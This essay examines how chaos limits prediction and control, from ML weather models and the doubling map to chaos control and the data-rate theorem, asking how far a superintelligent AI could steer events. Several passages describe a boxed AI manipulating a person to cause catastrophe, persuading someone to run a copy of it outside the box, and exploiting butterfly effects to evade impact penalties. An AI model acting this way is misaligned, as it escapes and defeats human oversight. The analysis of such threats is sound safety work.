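Since 2023, forecasters have been able to compare physics-based models with neural networks such as Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about 40 years of reconstructed weather records and don't solve the equations of physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, say that these networks beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of skill and need far less computing power to run. An earlier estimate had put the data needed to forecast the weather from records alone at around $10^{30}$ years, but it assumed a forecaster who looks for past days that resemble today, which is not how neural networks work. An argument that prediction is impossible may therefore rule out only one way of predicting.

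These models do not show Lorenz's effect. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather by starting pairs of forecasts from slightly different states, then shrinking the differences a thousandfold. The tiny differences grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but not in Pangu-Weather. In 2026, the same two researchers found that the effect was also missing from other AI models with quite different designs.

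Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out the fastest and smallest motions. They demonstrated the effect on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow variables forecast them well, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. A network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. They conclude that the first kind of model learns the average effect of the small motions without their rapid error growth.

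The team saw the same pattern in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0, but tiny errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in a physics-based model. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. In the simplified system, the team could also change which variables a network received while keeping the time step fixed.

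The AI models are still chaotic. Vonich and Hakim found that errors in GraphCast double about once a day after the first few days. But they suspect that it may be correct for the models to leave out the faster error growth, because small motions may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz's argument assumes. To test how far ahead GraphCast could forecast, they took 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the starting state for each until the forecast matched the actual weather. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in weather records.

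The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and all 732 attempts succeeded. In a smaller set, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33. Because of chaos, longer forecasts still needed increasingly fine adjustments, and to go beyond 14 days the researchers had to switch to numbers with twice as many binary digits.

This was hindsight, because the method requires the weather it is meant to predict as an input. It isn't surprising that a good starting state exists, since the atmosphere's actual state on the day led to the weather that followed. According to *How chaotic is chaos?*, any tiny region of a chaotic system's possible states contains starting points for almost every later outcome. A search over millions of adjustable numbers might well find a starting point that fits weather already known. The more informative result is that a model that can't represent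 small motions followed the real weather's large patterns for about a month.

The first study already contained a reason for doubt. When the researchers ran Pangu-Weather from GraphCast's adjusted starting states, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustment was evidently correcting for faults in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, looked into this by keeping the starting state fixed and adjusting the network separately for each forecast. Over ten days, adjusting the network cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the network's size, cut the error at day ten by 71%. Since either change can produce the improvement, the improvement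 doesn't show whether the starting state was wrong.

They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the changes cut GraphCast's error by only 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14% without the rule. So some of the changes probably corrected real errors in the starting state. But the researchers now say their findings make it less certain that the month-long result shows a longer natural limit, and they ask where the line falls between meaningful matching and overfitting.

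Two weeks is still a reasonable estimate of how far ahead detailed weather can be predicted. Large, slow patterns may be predictable for longer, as *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues on mathematical grounds, but its evidence for this also comes from GraphCast alone. Nobody has yet found a way to identify the better starting states before the weather happens.

### From "cannot predict" to a ceiling on skill

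A limit on prediction doesn't by itself limit what an agent can do. Heninger argues briefly that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently, so there is "a ceiling on your abilities". The full argument has more steps.

1. The system is chaotic in the respects that matter for the task.
2. No intelligence can remove all uncertainty about the system's present state.
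3. So no intelligence can predict what exactly the system will do beyond its forecast horizon.
4. Doing the task better would require such predictions.
5. So there is a level of skill at the task that no amount of intelligence can exceed.

To conclude that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people, one also has to add that people are already close to that level.

Even a superintelligence would face some uncertainty. Heninger and Johnson list imprecise instruments, untested theories, rounding errors, outside disturbances, heat and quantum effects as sources, and a superintelligence could reduce only some of them. If a system is chaotic, this uncertainty limits how far ahead it can be predicted. Chaos is easy to prove for three discs on a table but much harder to prove for most things that matter in human affairs. AI Impacts thinks that markets and complicated food webs probably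 involve some chaos, but describes both as hard cases. Even single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others.

Even when nobody can predict a particular outcome of a chaotic system, its statistics may be predictable. In Guinn's recurrence, nobody can predict the value of $x$ after a thousand steps, but it will certainly lie between −2 and 2. Similarly, a casino can forecast its annual takings without being able to predict a single spin of the roulette wheel. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable and that a superintelligence might be better than people at working them out. They add that in some systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started. Long-run averages are less useful for predicting those systems.

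Statistical forecasts can be enough to act on. Palmer describes how weather centres run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and use the spread to estimate probabilities. Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food, medicine and shelter. Some now choose a threshold in advance and send supplies once the forecast probability of extreme weather exceeds it. They have become better at disaster relief even though no one can predict exactly where the storm will go.

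The weakest step is therefore the claim that better performance requires predictions that chaos makes impossible. The commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* who asked about 13 bounces called it a non sequitur, because Heninger starts with an idealised table that has no players and ends with a conclusion about players' skill. Heninger himself observes that professionals score most of their points by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table, and the commenter argues that control usually works this way.

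Chaos sets a ceiling on performance when a task can only be done by predicting the chaotic system, such as naming the disc that the ball will hit on its twentieth bounce. For broader tasks, chaos may reduce the value of extra intelligence without making it worthless. AI Impacts concedes that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. Heninger and Johnson add that there are "undoubtedly many tasks" in which humans are still far from the best possible performance.

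### Does the argument prove too much?

The LessWrong post that defends the contest claim objects that this reasoning would also rule out human achievement. In the post's summary, the argument is that chaos is common and achieving goals requires prediction, but chaotic systems can't be predicted, so planning is limited and superintelligence is therefore impossible. The same logic would apply to humans, yet humans exist and their plans have put people on the Moon.

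The critics obviously accept that humans are possible, so the post takes them to assume that little predictable structure is left to find. Any argument for that assumption would have to allow for the progress people still expect to make, while ruling out every way of avoiding a chaotic system or altering it to make it predictable.

The objection works well against Guinn. Neither a chimpanzee nor a meteorologist can forecast a storm two months away, and the horizon formula applies to both. Yet people are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees, mostly because they discovered how to do things that don't depend on forecasting storms. A shared horizon therefore doesn't imply roughly equal power over the future.

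The appeal to human achievements works less well against Heninger's claim about pinball. No human can predict the twentieth bounce, so human achievements don't disprove this limit. Heninger anticipated the objection, asking in his essay how some people get so much better at pinball if nobody can predict the ball. He answered that they avoid the chaos, which keeps the claim about bounces but gives up any general claim about skill at the game. Anyone who argues that such limits would constrain a superintelligence must show that its plans could not avoid a step that depends on predicting a chaotic system.

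The remaining gains can still be large despite diminishing returns. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts have improved at a steady, linear pace, and guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem. That steady improvement has made forecasts a few days ahead good enough for relief agencies to act on. Scientists have studied the limits of prediction more closely in weather than in any other field, yet machine-learning models have still improved on the best physics-based forecasts.

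## How much a single early action could control

Chaos makes the future hard to predict, but it also lets small causes have large effects, so a single early action might seem enough to control distant events. If a butterfly can change the path of a hurricane, perhaps a machine that understood the atmosphere well enough could steer the hurricane with one small, well-chosen disturbance. How much such an action can control is easiest to test in a system simple enough to solve exactly.

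### Nudging the doubling map

The doubling map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and keeps only the part after the point:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k \bmod 1$$

A rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part of the result turns 0.3 into 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4. The rule is chaotic because a small gap between two starting points doubles at every step.

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point drops off. After $n$ steps, the first $n$ digits of the starting number are gone, and digit $n+1$ comes first. The state is in the upper half of the range if that digit is 1 and in the lower half if it is 0.

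Suppose an agent wants the state to be in the upper half after $n$ steps. If digit $n+1$ is already 1, it does nothing. If the digit is 0, it adds

$$2^{-(n+1)}$$

to the starting number, which $n$ doublings turn into a shift of exactly one half. For $n = 30$, the nudge is about 5 parts in 10 billion.

The one-act claim is true in this system, because one tiny push determines which half the state will be in 30 steps later. But the agent has to know whether to push. If it knows the first 30 digits of the starting number but not the 31st, the state is equally likely to end up in either half with or without a push, so the agent's chance of success is one half.

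To bring about a more exact outcome, the agent needs more knowledge but not a stronger push. If the system is to land in a chosen interval one millionth of the range wide after 30 steps, the agent must know the starting point and control the size of its push to about 50 binary digits, or one part in $10^{15}$. Thirty of those digits are needed to offset the chaos and the other twenty to specify the outcome.

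Heninger and Johnson say the most precise measurement ever made is of the electron's magnetic moment, to nine significant digits. That is about 30 binary digits, one too few for the 30-step task. The best atomic clocks are in fact more precise, reaching about 18 decimal digits, but even that would cover slightly fewer than 60 steps.

If the agent could set the state to whatever it chose, instead of nudging it from an unknown position, it would not need to measure the state first. But it would have to set the state as precisely as it would otherwise have had to measure it.

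### Disturbances after the act

In the doubling map, nothing interferes after the push. Now suppose that a small disturbance $\xi_k$ enters at every step:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + \xi_k \bmod 1$$

After $n$ steps the state is

$$x_n = 2^n x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 2^{\,n-1-k}\,\xi_k \bmod 1$$

By step $n$, the first disturbance has doubled $n-1$ times, the second $n-2$ times, and so on. If a typical disturbance has size $\sigma$, their combined effect is roughly $2^n\sigma$, which fills the whole range once $n$ reaches about $\log_2(1/\sigma)$. With disturbances of one millionth, that takes about 20 steps. Even perfect knowledge of the starting point doesn't extend the forecast beyond that, because the disturbances now limit how far ahead one can predict. The nudge meant to determine the state at step 30 is about 2,000 times smaller than the first disturbance after it.

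To control step 30, the agent would also have to foresee the disturbances. It would need to know the first to about ten binary digits, the second to about nine, and so on down to about one digit for the tenth, which makes about 55 digits in total. Later disturbances come too late to grow large.

In human affairs, the disturbances might be a delayed train or a phone call from a relative. These have causes outside the conversation that the AI is trying to exploit, so to plan one person's day exactly, the AI would also have to know about everyone who might call them. If some disturbances start with truly random quantum events, the AI couldn't predict them however much it knew.

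### What a controller has to know

In 2000 two physicists, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general relation between knowledge and control. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has none. Their theorem is

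$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left-hand side is the uncertainty that a controller removes when it observes the system before acting. The first term on the right is the most that any action could remove without observing the system, and $I(X;C)$ is the information that the controller $C$ has gathered about the system's state $X$. Observation therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty for each bit of information it gathers.

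A coin lies under a cup, and a controller can either leave it alone or turn it over. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty about which side ends up on top. If it looks first, it can always end with heads, so it gains one bit of control from one bit of information. If it misreads the coin 10% of the time, it gathers only 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of uncertainty. The first term on the right covers actions that don't require looking, such as picking the coin up and putting it down heads up.

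Better reasoning doesn't remove these limits. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses information theory to describe related limits on any controller, including one based on deep learning, that keeps a system stable using only what it has already observed. A superintelligence might gather more information than people do, or waste less of it, but it would still need that information.

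Touchette and Lloyd also consider a system that stays chaotic whichever available action the controller takes. If the controller can't observe the system, the best it can do is pick the action under which uncertainty grows most slowly. They cite work by Schack and Caves on systems that are extremely sensitive to outside disturbances. To keep uncertainty about such a system tolerable, an observer needs information about the disturbances, and the ratio of the information needed to the uncertainty it removes grows exponentially with time.

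The theorem accounts for how much information an agent uses, but not for how hard that information is to get. In the undisturbed doubling map, the agent's decision depends only on digit 31, so it gains one bit of control from one bit of information, exactly as the theorem permits. But real instruments measure the coarse digits first, so an agent that wants digit 31 will normally also have to measure the 30 digits before it, even though it has no use for them.

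A little knowledge can also give an agent far more control than the theorem seems to allow. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a LessWrong post by dr s (2023), describes a rule that compares the first digits of an agent's action with a secret key. If they match, the rest of the action is copied to the target. Suppose the key has one binary digit and the target has 100 random ones. An agent that guesses the key removes about half of the uncertainty about the target, while an agent that has seen the key removes all 100 bits, so one bit of observation adds about 50 bits of control.

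This is consistent with the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* makes clear that the first term is the largest reduction in uncertainty that a blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, including one in which the key matches the agent's guess. In this example that term is already 100 bits. Passwords work in much the same way, so an AI that learned a few secret digits might gain a great deal of power, but only if someone had built a system that responds to them. In the doubling map, no blind action reduces the uncertainty, whatever the starting distribution, so each bit the agent learns can reduce it by only one bit.

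### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, asks which facts about one part of the world still matter far away. His example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a gear. Every chunk of its metal carries information about the gear's overall rotation. But once that rotation is known, the rattling in one chunk gives no information about the rattling in a distant chunk.

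He reaches a similar conclusion about long chains of cause and effect in what he calls the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. A long enough chain transmits only the information that every link passes on perfectly. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but the total energy stays the same. Someone who examines the box much later can work out how much energy it started with, but almost nothing about where the molecules were.

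The result means that an agent can influence the gas without controlling it. Nudging one molecule will eventually change the position of nearly every other molecule in the box. But an agent that is even slightly uncertain about the rest of the gas can't predict those changes, and for all it knows, any later arrangement is about as likely with the nudge as without it. Heating the gas, by contrast, has a later effect that the agent can predict.

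The Telephone Theorem describes the limit of a very long chain. It doesn't give the rate of information loss or identify which quantities last in politics or war. Many effects of a conversation are only a few links away, and some of its results may be durable. A text that thousands of people have copied, for example, survives the loss of any one copy.

Wentworth has also shown that the optimisation an agent applies to a distant target, measured in bits, can't exceed the optimisation it applies to its own direct outputs. The same reasoning works for any narrow link in a chain, such as the tone of voice in the story about the boxed AI. Suppose that the person would otherwise have used one of 16 distinguishable tones, all equally likely, and that the AI's remark has no effect except through the tone. Whichever tone the AI brings about would have occurred one time in 16 anyway. So if the catastrophe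 has probability $p_1$ with the AI's remark and $p_0$ without it, then

$$p_0 \ge \frac{p_1}{16}$$

The AI can make the catastrophe at most 16 times as likely. If the chance of catastrophe was one in a trillion, even the best choice of tone would raise it to at most 16 in a trillion.

A defender of the story can fairly reply that voices vary in far more than 16 ways and that chaos could make even inaudible differences matter. Thirty independent two-way differences would allow a factor of about a billion. The limit is also looser if the AI can produce a tone the person would hardly ever have used. But to use inaudible differences, the AI would have to set them all by choosing words for someone else to hear, and it would still need to know which combination led to the nanofactories.

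### Moving a simulated hurricane

Weather researchers have calculated one-time changes that would redirect a simulated storm. One of them, Ross Hoffman, suggested in 2002 that a series of small, precisely calculated disturbances might control the world's weather. He and his colleagues then tested part of the idea on simulations of Hurricane Iniki, which hit the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992.

In *Using 4D-VAR to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner used 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational analysis) to change a simulated storm's path. Forecasters normally use 4D-Var to find the smallest change to a model's starting state that makes the forecast fit the observations. The researchers replaced the observations with the goal of having the storm about 100 km further west six hours later. In both cases they tried, the technique found a starting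 state that put the storm there. The altered and unaltered storms appeared to move apart exponentially, as one would expect if the changes exploited chaos.

In 2005 the team turned from moving storms to weakening them. In *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues looked for temperature changes that would reduce wind damage from Iniki and from Hurricane Andrew, which devastated southern Florida in 1992. In the Andrew simulation, winds over land had dropped below the damaging level by the sixth hour, but by the eighth, damaging winds were spreading inland again. The researchers concluded that a real attempt would probably need repeated interventions.

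The changes that diverted Iniki and weakened Andrew were small for a hurricane, no more than 3 to 5 degrees according to Discover's *Harnessing the Weather*. But they were enormous compared with anything a butterfly could do. For Andrew, the technique could adjust the temperature separately at every point of a 200 by 200 by 10 grid, a total of 400,000 choices.

Hoffman and colleagues describe the energy required as "enormous". One of their ideas for supplying it was an orbiting solar power station that could beam down 6 gigawatts. Such a station would take roughly six months to supply the $10^{17}$ joules or so needed to warm all the air above a square 100 km on each side by one degree Celsius. In preliminary tests, halving the grid spacing more than halved the energy needed. The team hoped to find changes that need much less energy by using much finer models, but they hadn't shown that the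 trend continues.

The experiments also assumed perfect knowledge. The researchers treated the unaltered simulation as reality, so they knew its starting state exactly. They also used the same model to choose the changes and to test them, with no unforeseen disturbances. In one partial check, the Andrew changes still worked in a simulation with more realistic physics and a grid three times finer. This suggests that a plan can work despite some errors in the model, but the check did not test the effect of errors in measuring the storm.

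*Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization* (2019), a later study of which changes would strengthen a storm most, notes further simplifications in this work. The earlier researchers represented the hurricane with an artificial, symmetrical vortex inserted into the weather model, and they allowed changes only at the start.

Timing is another difficulty for a single action. Hoffman and colleagues point out that an early intervention can be smaller because it has longer to grow, but the storm is less predictable that far ahead. A hurricane's internal motions change within a day or less, which limits how early anyone could usefully calculate a change to them. The team suggests either adjusting the storm regularly or altering the large-scale winds around it several days ahead. The second option is a single early act of a sort, but it changes something big and slow,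 more like turning Wentworth's gear than disturbing its atoms.

*Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather* (Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn, 2011) proposes using the same calculation to warn of disasters such as tornado outbreaks. Forecasters would look for the smallest change in today's weather that would lead to the disaster. If that change is smaller than the uncertainty in the observations, they shouldn't rule the disaster out, because the atmosphere may already be in a state that leads to it.

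If a push meant to control a storm is smaller than the measurement error, the planner can't tell whether the push is needed. The storm may already be on the desired path, in which case the push could send it somewhere else.

### Deliberate butterfly effects

The LessWrong reply to Heninger and Johnson calls chaotic systems "steerable", but only given sufficiently precise measurement and modelling. It claims that if an agent has even a tiny influence on a system, some finite precision would be enough for the agent to largely control the system as far ahead as it likes.

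The undisturbed doubling map supports this claim, since 31 digits are enough for 30 steps. But the required precision, though finite, may be unattainable if errors double hundreds of times. If the system also receives random disturbances, even exact knowledge of its starting state is not enough. The claim therefore holds only for a system that is isolated, or whose disturbances the agent can also predict.

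The mathematician John D. Cook calls the belief that people can engineer butterfly effects the "optimistic fallacy". He illustrates it with a conversation from Cixin Liu's novel *Supernova Era*, in which one character hears about the butterfly and the hurricane and wants to be that butterfly. His friend replies with a short version of the argument from disturbances, saying that everyone is a butterfly, and so is every grain of sand and every drop of rain. Cook thinks the friend is also wrong to conclude that the world is unpredictable, because some parts of it plainly are predictable. Cook accepts that a small, deliberate effort sometimes has a large, intended result, but says chaos theory gives no reason to expect one.

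Potential victims can also add disturbances. A commenter on LessWrong suggests that people could base some decisions on high-quality random numbers that the AI can't influence. For instance, a prison that assigned guards' shifts by lot each morning would disrupt a plan that depended on a particular guard being at the gate next month.

Researchers who try to limit an AI's side effects have to take seriously the possibility that it could cause butterfly effects on purpose. One approach is to penalise the AI for its impact on anything outside its task. In a chaotic world, however, almost anything an AI does will change which hurricanes form years later. If the penalty counts all those changes, the AI can hardly do anything. If it ignores them, an AI that could control them might use them to influence the world without being penalised. Researchers illustrate this problem with a test case called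 Chaotic Hurricanes.

One suggestion is to use tools that reveal an AI's internal workings to check whether it is deliberately optimising a part of the world it should leave alone. Its proponent concedes that this may require philosophical progress on what optimisation is and what makes a thought refer to a particular thing.

The limits on prediction make the problem more manageable, because an AI can use a hurricane as a tool only if it can foresee, at least roughly, how its action will affect the storm. A penalty could therefore count any shift in the probabilities that the AI can predict and ignore other changes. The designers would need to know accurately what the AI can foresee, which might be hard if it is much more capable than they are.

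The LessWrong commenter who recommends random decisions also describes how a single action could reach a distant target, by starting a self-repairing process that keeps working towards it. The commenter compares this to a glider, a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that travels across a grid by continually rebuilding itself. An AI could do something similar by persuading someone to run a copy of it outside the box. It would need to foresee only that the copy would start and keep pursuing the goal, because the copy could observe events and correct its own mistakes.

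## Steering an unpredictable system by repeated correction

A copy of an AI that can watch events and correct its mistakes is in a much stronger position than an AI that speaks once. The doubling map shows roughly how much stronger. Disturbances of up to one millionth per step limit forecasts of the map to about 20 steps. But suppose a controller measures the state to within one millionth at every step, and then adds a small push of its own.

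The map has an orbit that alternates forever between 1/3 and 2/3. Without a controller, the state soon leaves this orbit, because any error $e_k$ doubles at each step. If the controller measures the error as $\hat e_k$ and pushes by $-2\hat e_k$, the next error is

$$e_{k+1} = 2(e_k - \hat e_k) + \xi_k$$

where $\xi_k$ is the new disturbance. Only the mistake in the latest measurement doubles. Once the state is on the orbit, the error therefore never exceeds three millionths, and no push needs to exceed eight millionths. The controller can say which half of the range the state will be in a million steps from now, yet it never looks more than one step ahead.

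Such small pushes are enough only because the alternating orbit already exists in the map. Holding the state at 0.3, which the map would turn into 0.6, takes a push of 0.3 at every step. An agent that wants to steer with small pushes has to choose among the orbits the system already has.

### Holding chaos with small nudges

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) turned this idea into a method that works even when the system's equations are unknown. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are paths it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. The method holds the system near a chosen orbit.

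1. Record some measurable quantity over time, and note the system's state whenever it passes through a chosen slice of its possible states. This turns a continuous motion into a sequence of points.
2. Look for points to which the system nearly returns. These reveal the unstable orbits. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how the system moves near the chosen point. In the simplest case, its distance from the point shrinks along one direction at each pass and grows along another, by a factor $\lambda_u$.
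4. Find something adjustable, such as a voltage, and measure how far the chosen point shifts when the setting changes slightly.
5. Wait until the system wanders close to the chosen point.
6. Change the setting just enough for the next pass to land on the shrinking direction. The system's own motion then carries it towards the point.
7. Measure again at every pass, and correct whatever error noise has introduced.

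Let $y_n$ be the system's distance from the chosen point along the growing direction, and $g$ the distance the point shifts in that direction per unit of adjustment. The required adjustment is

$$p_n = \frac{\lambda_u}{\lambda_u - 1}\cdot\frac{y_n}{g}$$

If $\lambda_u = 2$ and $g = 1$, the controller moves the chosen point outwards by twice the system's distance from it. The system is now on the inner side of the moved point, so as it moves away from that point, it lands on the point's original position, where the controller wanted it.

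When the formula gives an adjustment larger than the controller can make, the controller does nothing and waits for the system to come closer, which can take a long time. Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example of chaos. Their scaling law implies that making the largest allowed adjustment ten times smaller makes the average wait there about 15 times longer. *The control of chaos*, a review of the field, treats bringing a system to the desired place as a separate problem, called targeting.

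Noise can also push the system away from the chosen point. In the noisy tests on the Hénon map, the system stayed near that point most of the time but occasionally returned to chaotic motion until the controller stabilized it again. This happened less often when there was less noise. Later in 1990, other physicists used the method on a real physical system, without equations for it, and switched it between two orbits at will.

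Ott and colleagues thought chaos could be a great advantage to a designer, because small adjustments to a chaotic system can select any of a large number of orbits. In a system with one stable cycle, they would only change that cycle slightly. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) describe the paradox that the sensitivity that rules out long-range prediction also allows small adjustments to control the system.

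According to *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos*, the original method needs an extension to cover Hamiltonian systems, which include frictionless motion like that of Heninger's idealised pinball. Keeping a system on a repeating orbit, as the method does, is also a much simpler goal than bringing about a new event in the outside world.

### Experiments on simulated weather

Since 2022, weather researchers have tested feedback control in simulations that hide the true state from the controller. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) started with the three equations Lorenz published in 1963. The system circles in one of two regions, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and switches between them at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it in one wing.

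The controller received noisy readings about nine times per loop and ran three slightly different forecasts after each one. If any forecast switched wings, the controller nudged the system at every time step until the next reading. It based the direction of the nudges on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

The researchers ran each setting 40 times, for about 107 loops each, and counted a run as a success only if the system never left its wing. With nudges of 0.05 units, 39 of the 40 runs succeeded, even though the controller never forecast more than four loops ahead. Each nudge was less than 4% of the typical error in a reading and about 9% of the distance the system moved in one time step.

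A switch takes about 2.3 loops to develop on average, and control rarely worked when the forecasts covered fewer than 2.5 loops. Nudges of 0.02 succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs, and nudges of 0.5, ten times the effective size, succeeded in only 21. Random nudges were ineffective.

A more accurate estimate of the state did not always improve control. When the controller could read only one particular variable of the three, the error in its estimate was almost three times as large, yet it succeeded in all 40 runs with nudges from 0.03 to 0.1. Its forecasts were more spread out, which may have made it react to danger sooner.

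*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) moves on to a model with 40 variables arranged around a circle of latitude, in which errors double about every 2.1 days. The researchers used readings taken every six hours to try to prevent extreme values that would otherwise occur about twice a year. They prevented nearly all of these extremes in 100-year simulations when they used forecasts of at least four days and nudges larger than about 9% of the system's average movement per step.

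Hiding half of the variables from the controller made little difference. Taking readings every 24 hours instead of every six reduced the success rate and required more nudging. The controller also did worse when it could nudge only the site of the predicted extreme, preventing just over 60% of extremes.

Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*, raised that figure to 94% while pushing one site at a time. Whenever an extreme threatened, their controller tested a push at each of the 40 sites in ten seven-day forecasts and chose the site where the worst forecast outcome was mildest, repeating the choice every day. With pushes at up to two sites near the predicted extreme, it prevented 99.4% of extremes, leaving about one per century instead of 200.

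Part of this improvement came from a larger total intervention. When Mitsui and colleagues limited their one-site method to the same total as the earlier method, it prevented about 45% of extremes, fewer than the earlier method did.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Hoffman's team had assumed perfect knowledge, but this controller received only imperfect hourly observations. Every hour for 72 hours, it made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air wherever this would weaken the storm most.

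The storm weakened in every version tested except the one, of six, that allowed the fewest interventions. The effective spots were about 250 km from the storm's centre, and the area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, compared with the roughly 100,000 needed in an earlier study of ocean cooling. But the controller had to cut evaporation there by roughly 25 to 50% and keep moving to new places. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that this is feasible, and they leave the overall success rate to future work.

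The controller also had wind, humidity and temperature readings at every second grid point in each direction, with temperature accurate to a tenth of a degree, which is far more than anyone can measure inside a real cyclone. In all four experiments, the controller's model followed the same equations as the simulated world. Sun and colleagues say their approach cannot work if the model can't predict the extremes. The experiments show that feedback can cope with uncertainty about a system's state, but not how well it copes with wrong beliefs about how the system works.

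### The data-rate theorem

Feedback control still needs information, but it can collect the information gradually. Suppose a controller knows that the state lies somewhere in a range of width $W$, and that uncertainty grows by a factor $a$ at each step. A measurement that carries $R$ bits can distinguish $2^R$ cases, so at best it reduces the uncertainty after one step to

$$\frac{aW}{2^R}$$

A push moves the whole range of possible states without narrowing it. If fresh disturbances keep adding uncertainty, the controller can keep the total within bounds only if

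$$R > \log_2 a$$

This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem, which requires measurements to deliver information faster than the instability creates uncertainty. In a system with several unstable directions, the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits how much uncertainty an observation can remove, while the data-rate theorem determines how quickly observations must keep arriving.

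In Heninger's pinball example, errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, so a controller needs at least $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, of information for each bounce. Predicting the hundredth bounce before launch requires all 232 bits at the start, which means knowing the ball's position to about 70 more decimal places than the final prediction. A controller that can correct the ball after every bounce needs only about 2.3 bits at a time, and its measurements don't have to become more precise as the bounces add up.

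A ball moving at a metre per second across gaps of 5 cm bounces about 20 times a second, so correcting its path takes a minimum of roughly 46 bits per second, far less than an ordinary camera supplies. But a player's flippers can't touch the ball while it is among the discs. Heninger's limit on prediction therefore restricts a player who must leave the ball alone for a dozen bounces, but it has little bearing on one who can reach it at every bounce.

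### Speed, prediction and force

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI and the commenter who asked about 13 bounces, made this case at length in reply to Heninger. He says that professional pinball players can go for days without losing a ball, and that they stop mainly because of fatigue. He cites no records, but if he is right, players can avoid the chaotic parts of the table so well that chaos hardly limits how long they can play.

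He adds that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. His example is the tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. The plasma is so unstable that without control it would dissipate in milliseconds. The control systems aren't very clever, but they are fast enough to correct each deviation while it is still small.

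The horizon formula shows how good these substitutes are. Let $\delta$ be the error in a controller's measurements and $U$ the largest error it has the power to undo. It must make its next correction within a time of about

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{U}{\delta}$$

With repeated correction, the limit on prediction still applies, but to the time between corrections rather than to the whole plan. That time grows only logarithmically with more force or more precise instruments, so a controller that is a few Lyapunov times too slow would need many times more force or precision. Gwern is right that speed, force and precision can substitute for one another, but speed is often the easiest to use and the hardest to replace.

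Balancing a stick depends on reacting quickly enough compared with how fast the tilt grows. If a weight sits on top of a light stick one metre long, a small tilt takes about a third of a second to grow 2.7-fold, and most people can learn to correct it in time. With a 10 cm stick, the same growth takes a tenth of a second, so the tilt grows about sevenfold before a person with a reaction time of a fifth of a second responds.

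Gwern's most striking example needs no measurement at all. Kapitza's pendulum is a pendulum that stands upside down because its pivot vibrates rapidly up and down. If the pivot moves a distance $a$ either side of its middle position, at an angular frequency $\omega$, a pendulum of length $l$ stays up when

$$a\omega > \sqrt{2gl}$$

where $g$ is now the acceleration due to gravity. For a 10 cm pendulum and a movement of 1 cm each way, about 23 vibrations per second are enough. This doesn't violate the data-rate theorem, because the vibration makes the upright position stable and small errors stop growing.

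Gwern goes too far when he argues that because chaotic systems are so sensitive at the points where they switch from one kind of behaviour to another, they must be extremely insensitive elsewhere, so a controller can concentrate on avoiding those points. The Lorenz equations behave somewhat like this, but the doubling map doubles small errors in every state. Someone would therefore have to find out whether a particular system has insensitive regions, and where they are.

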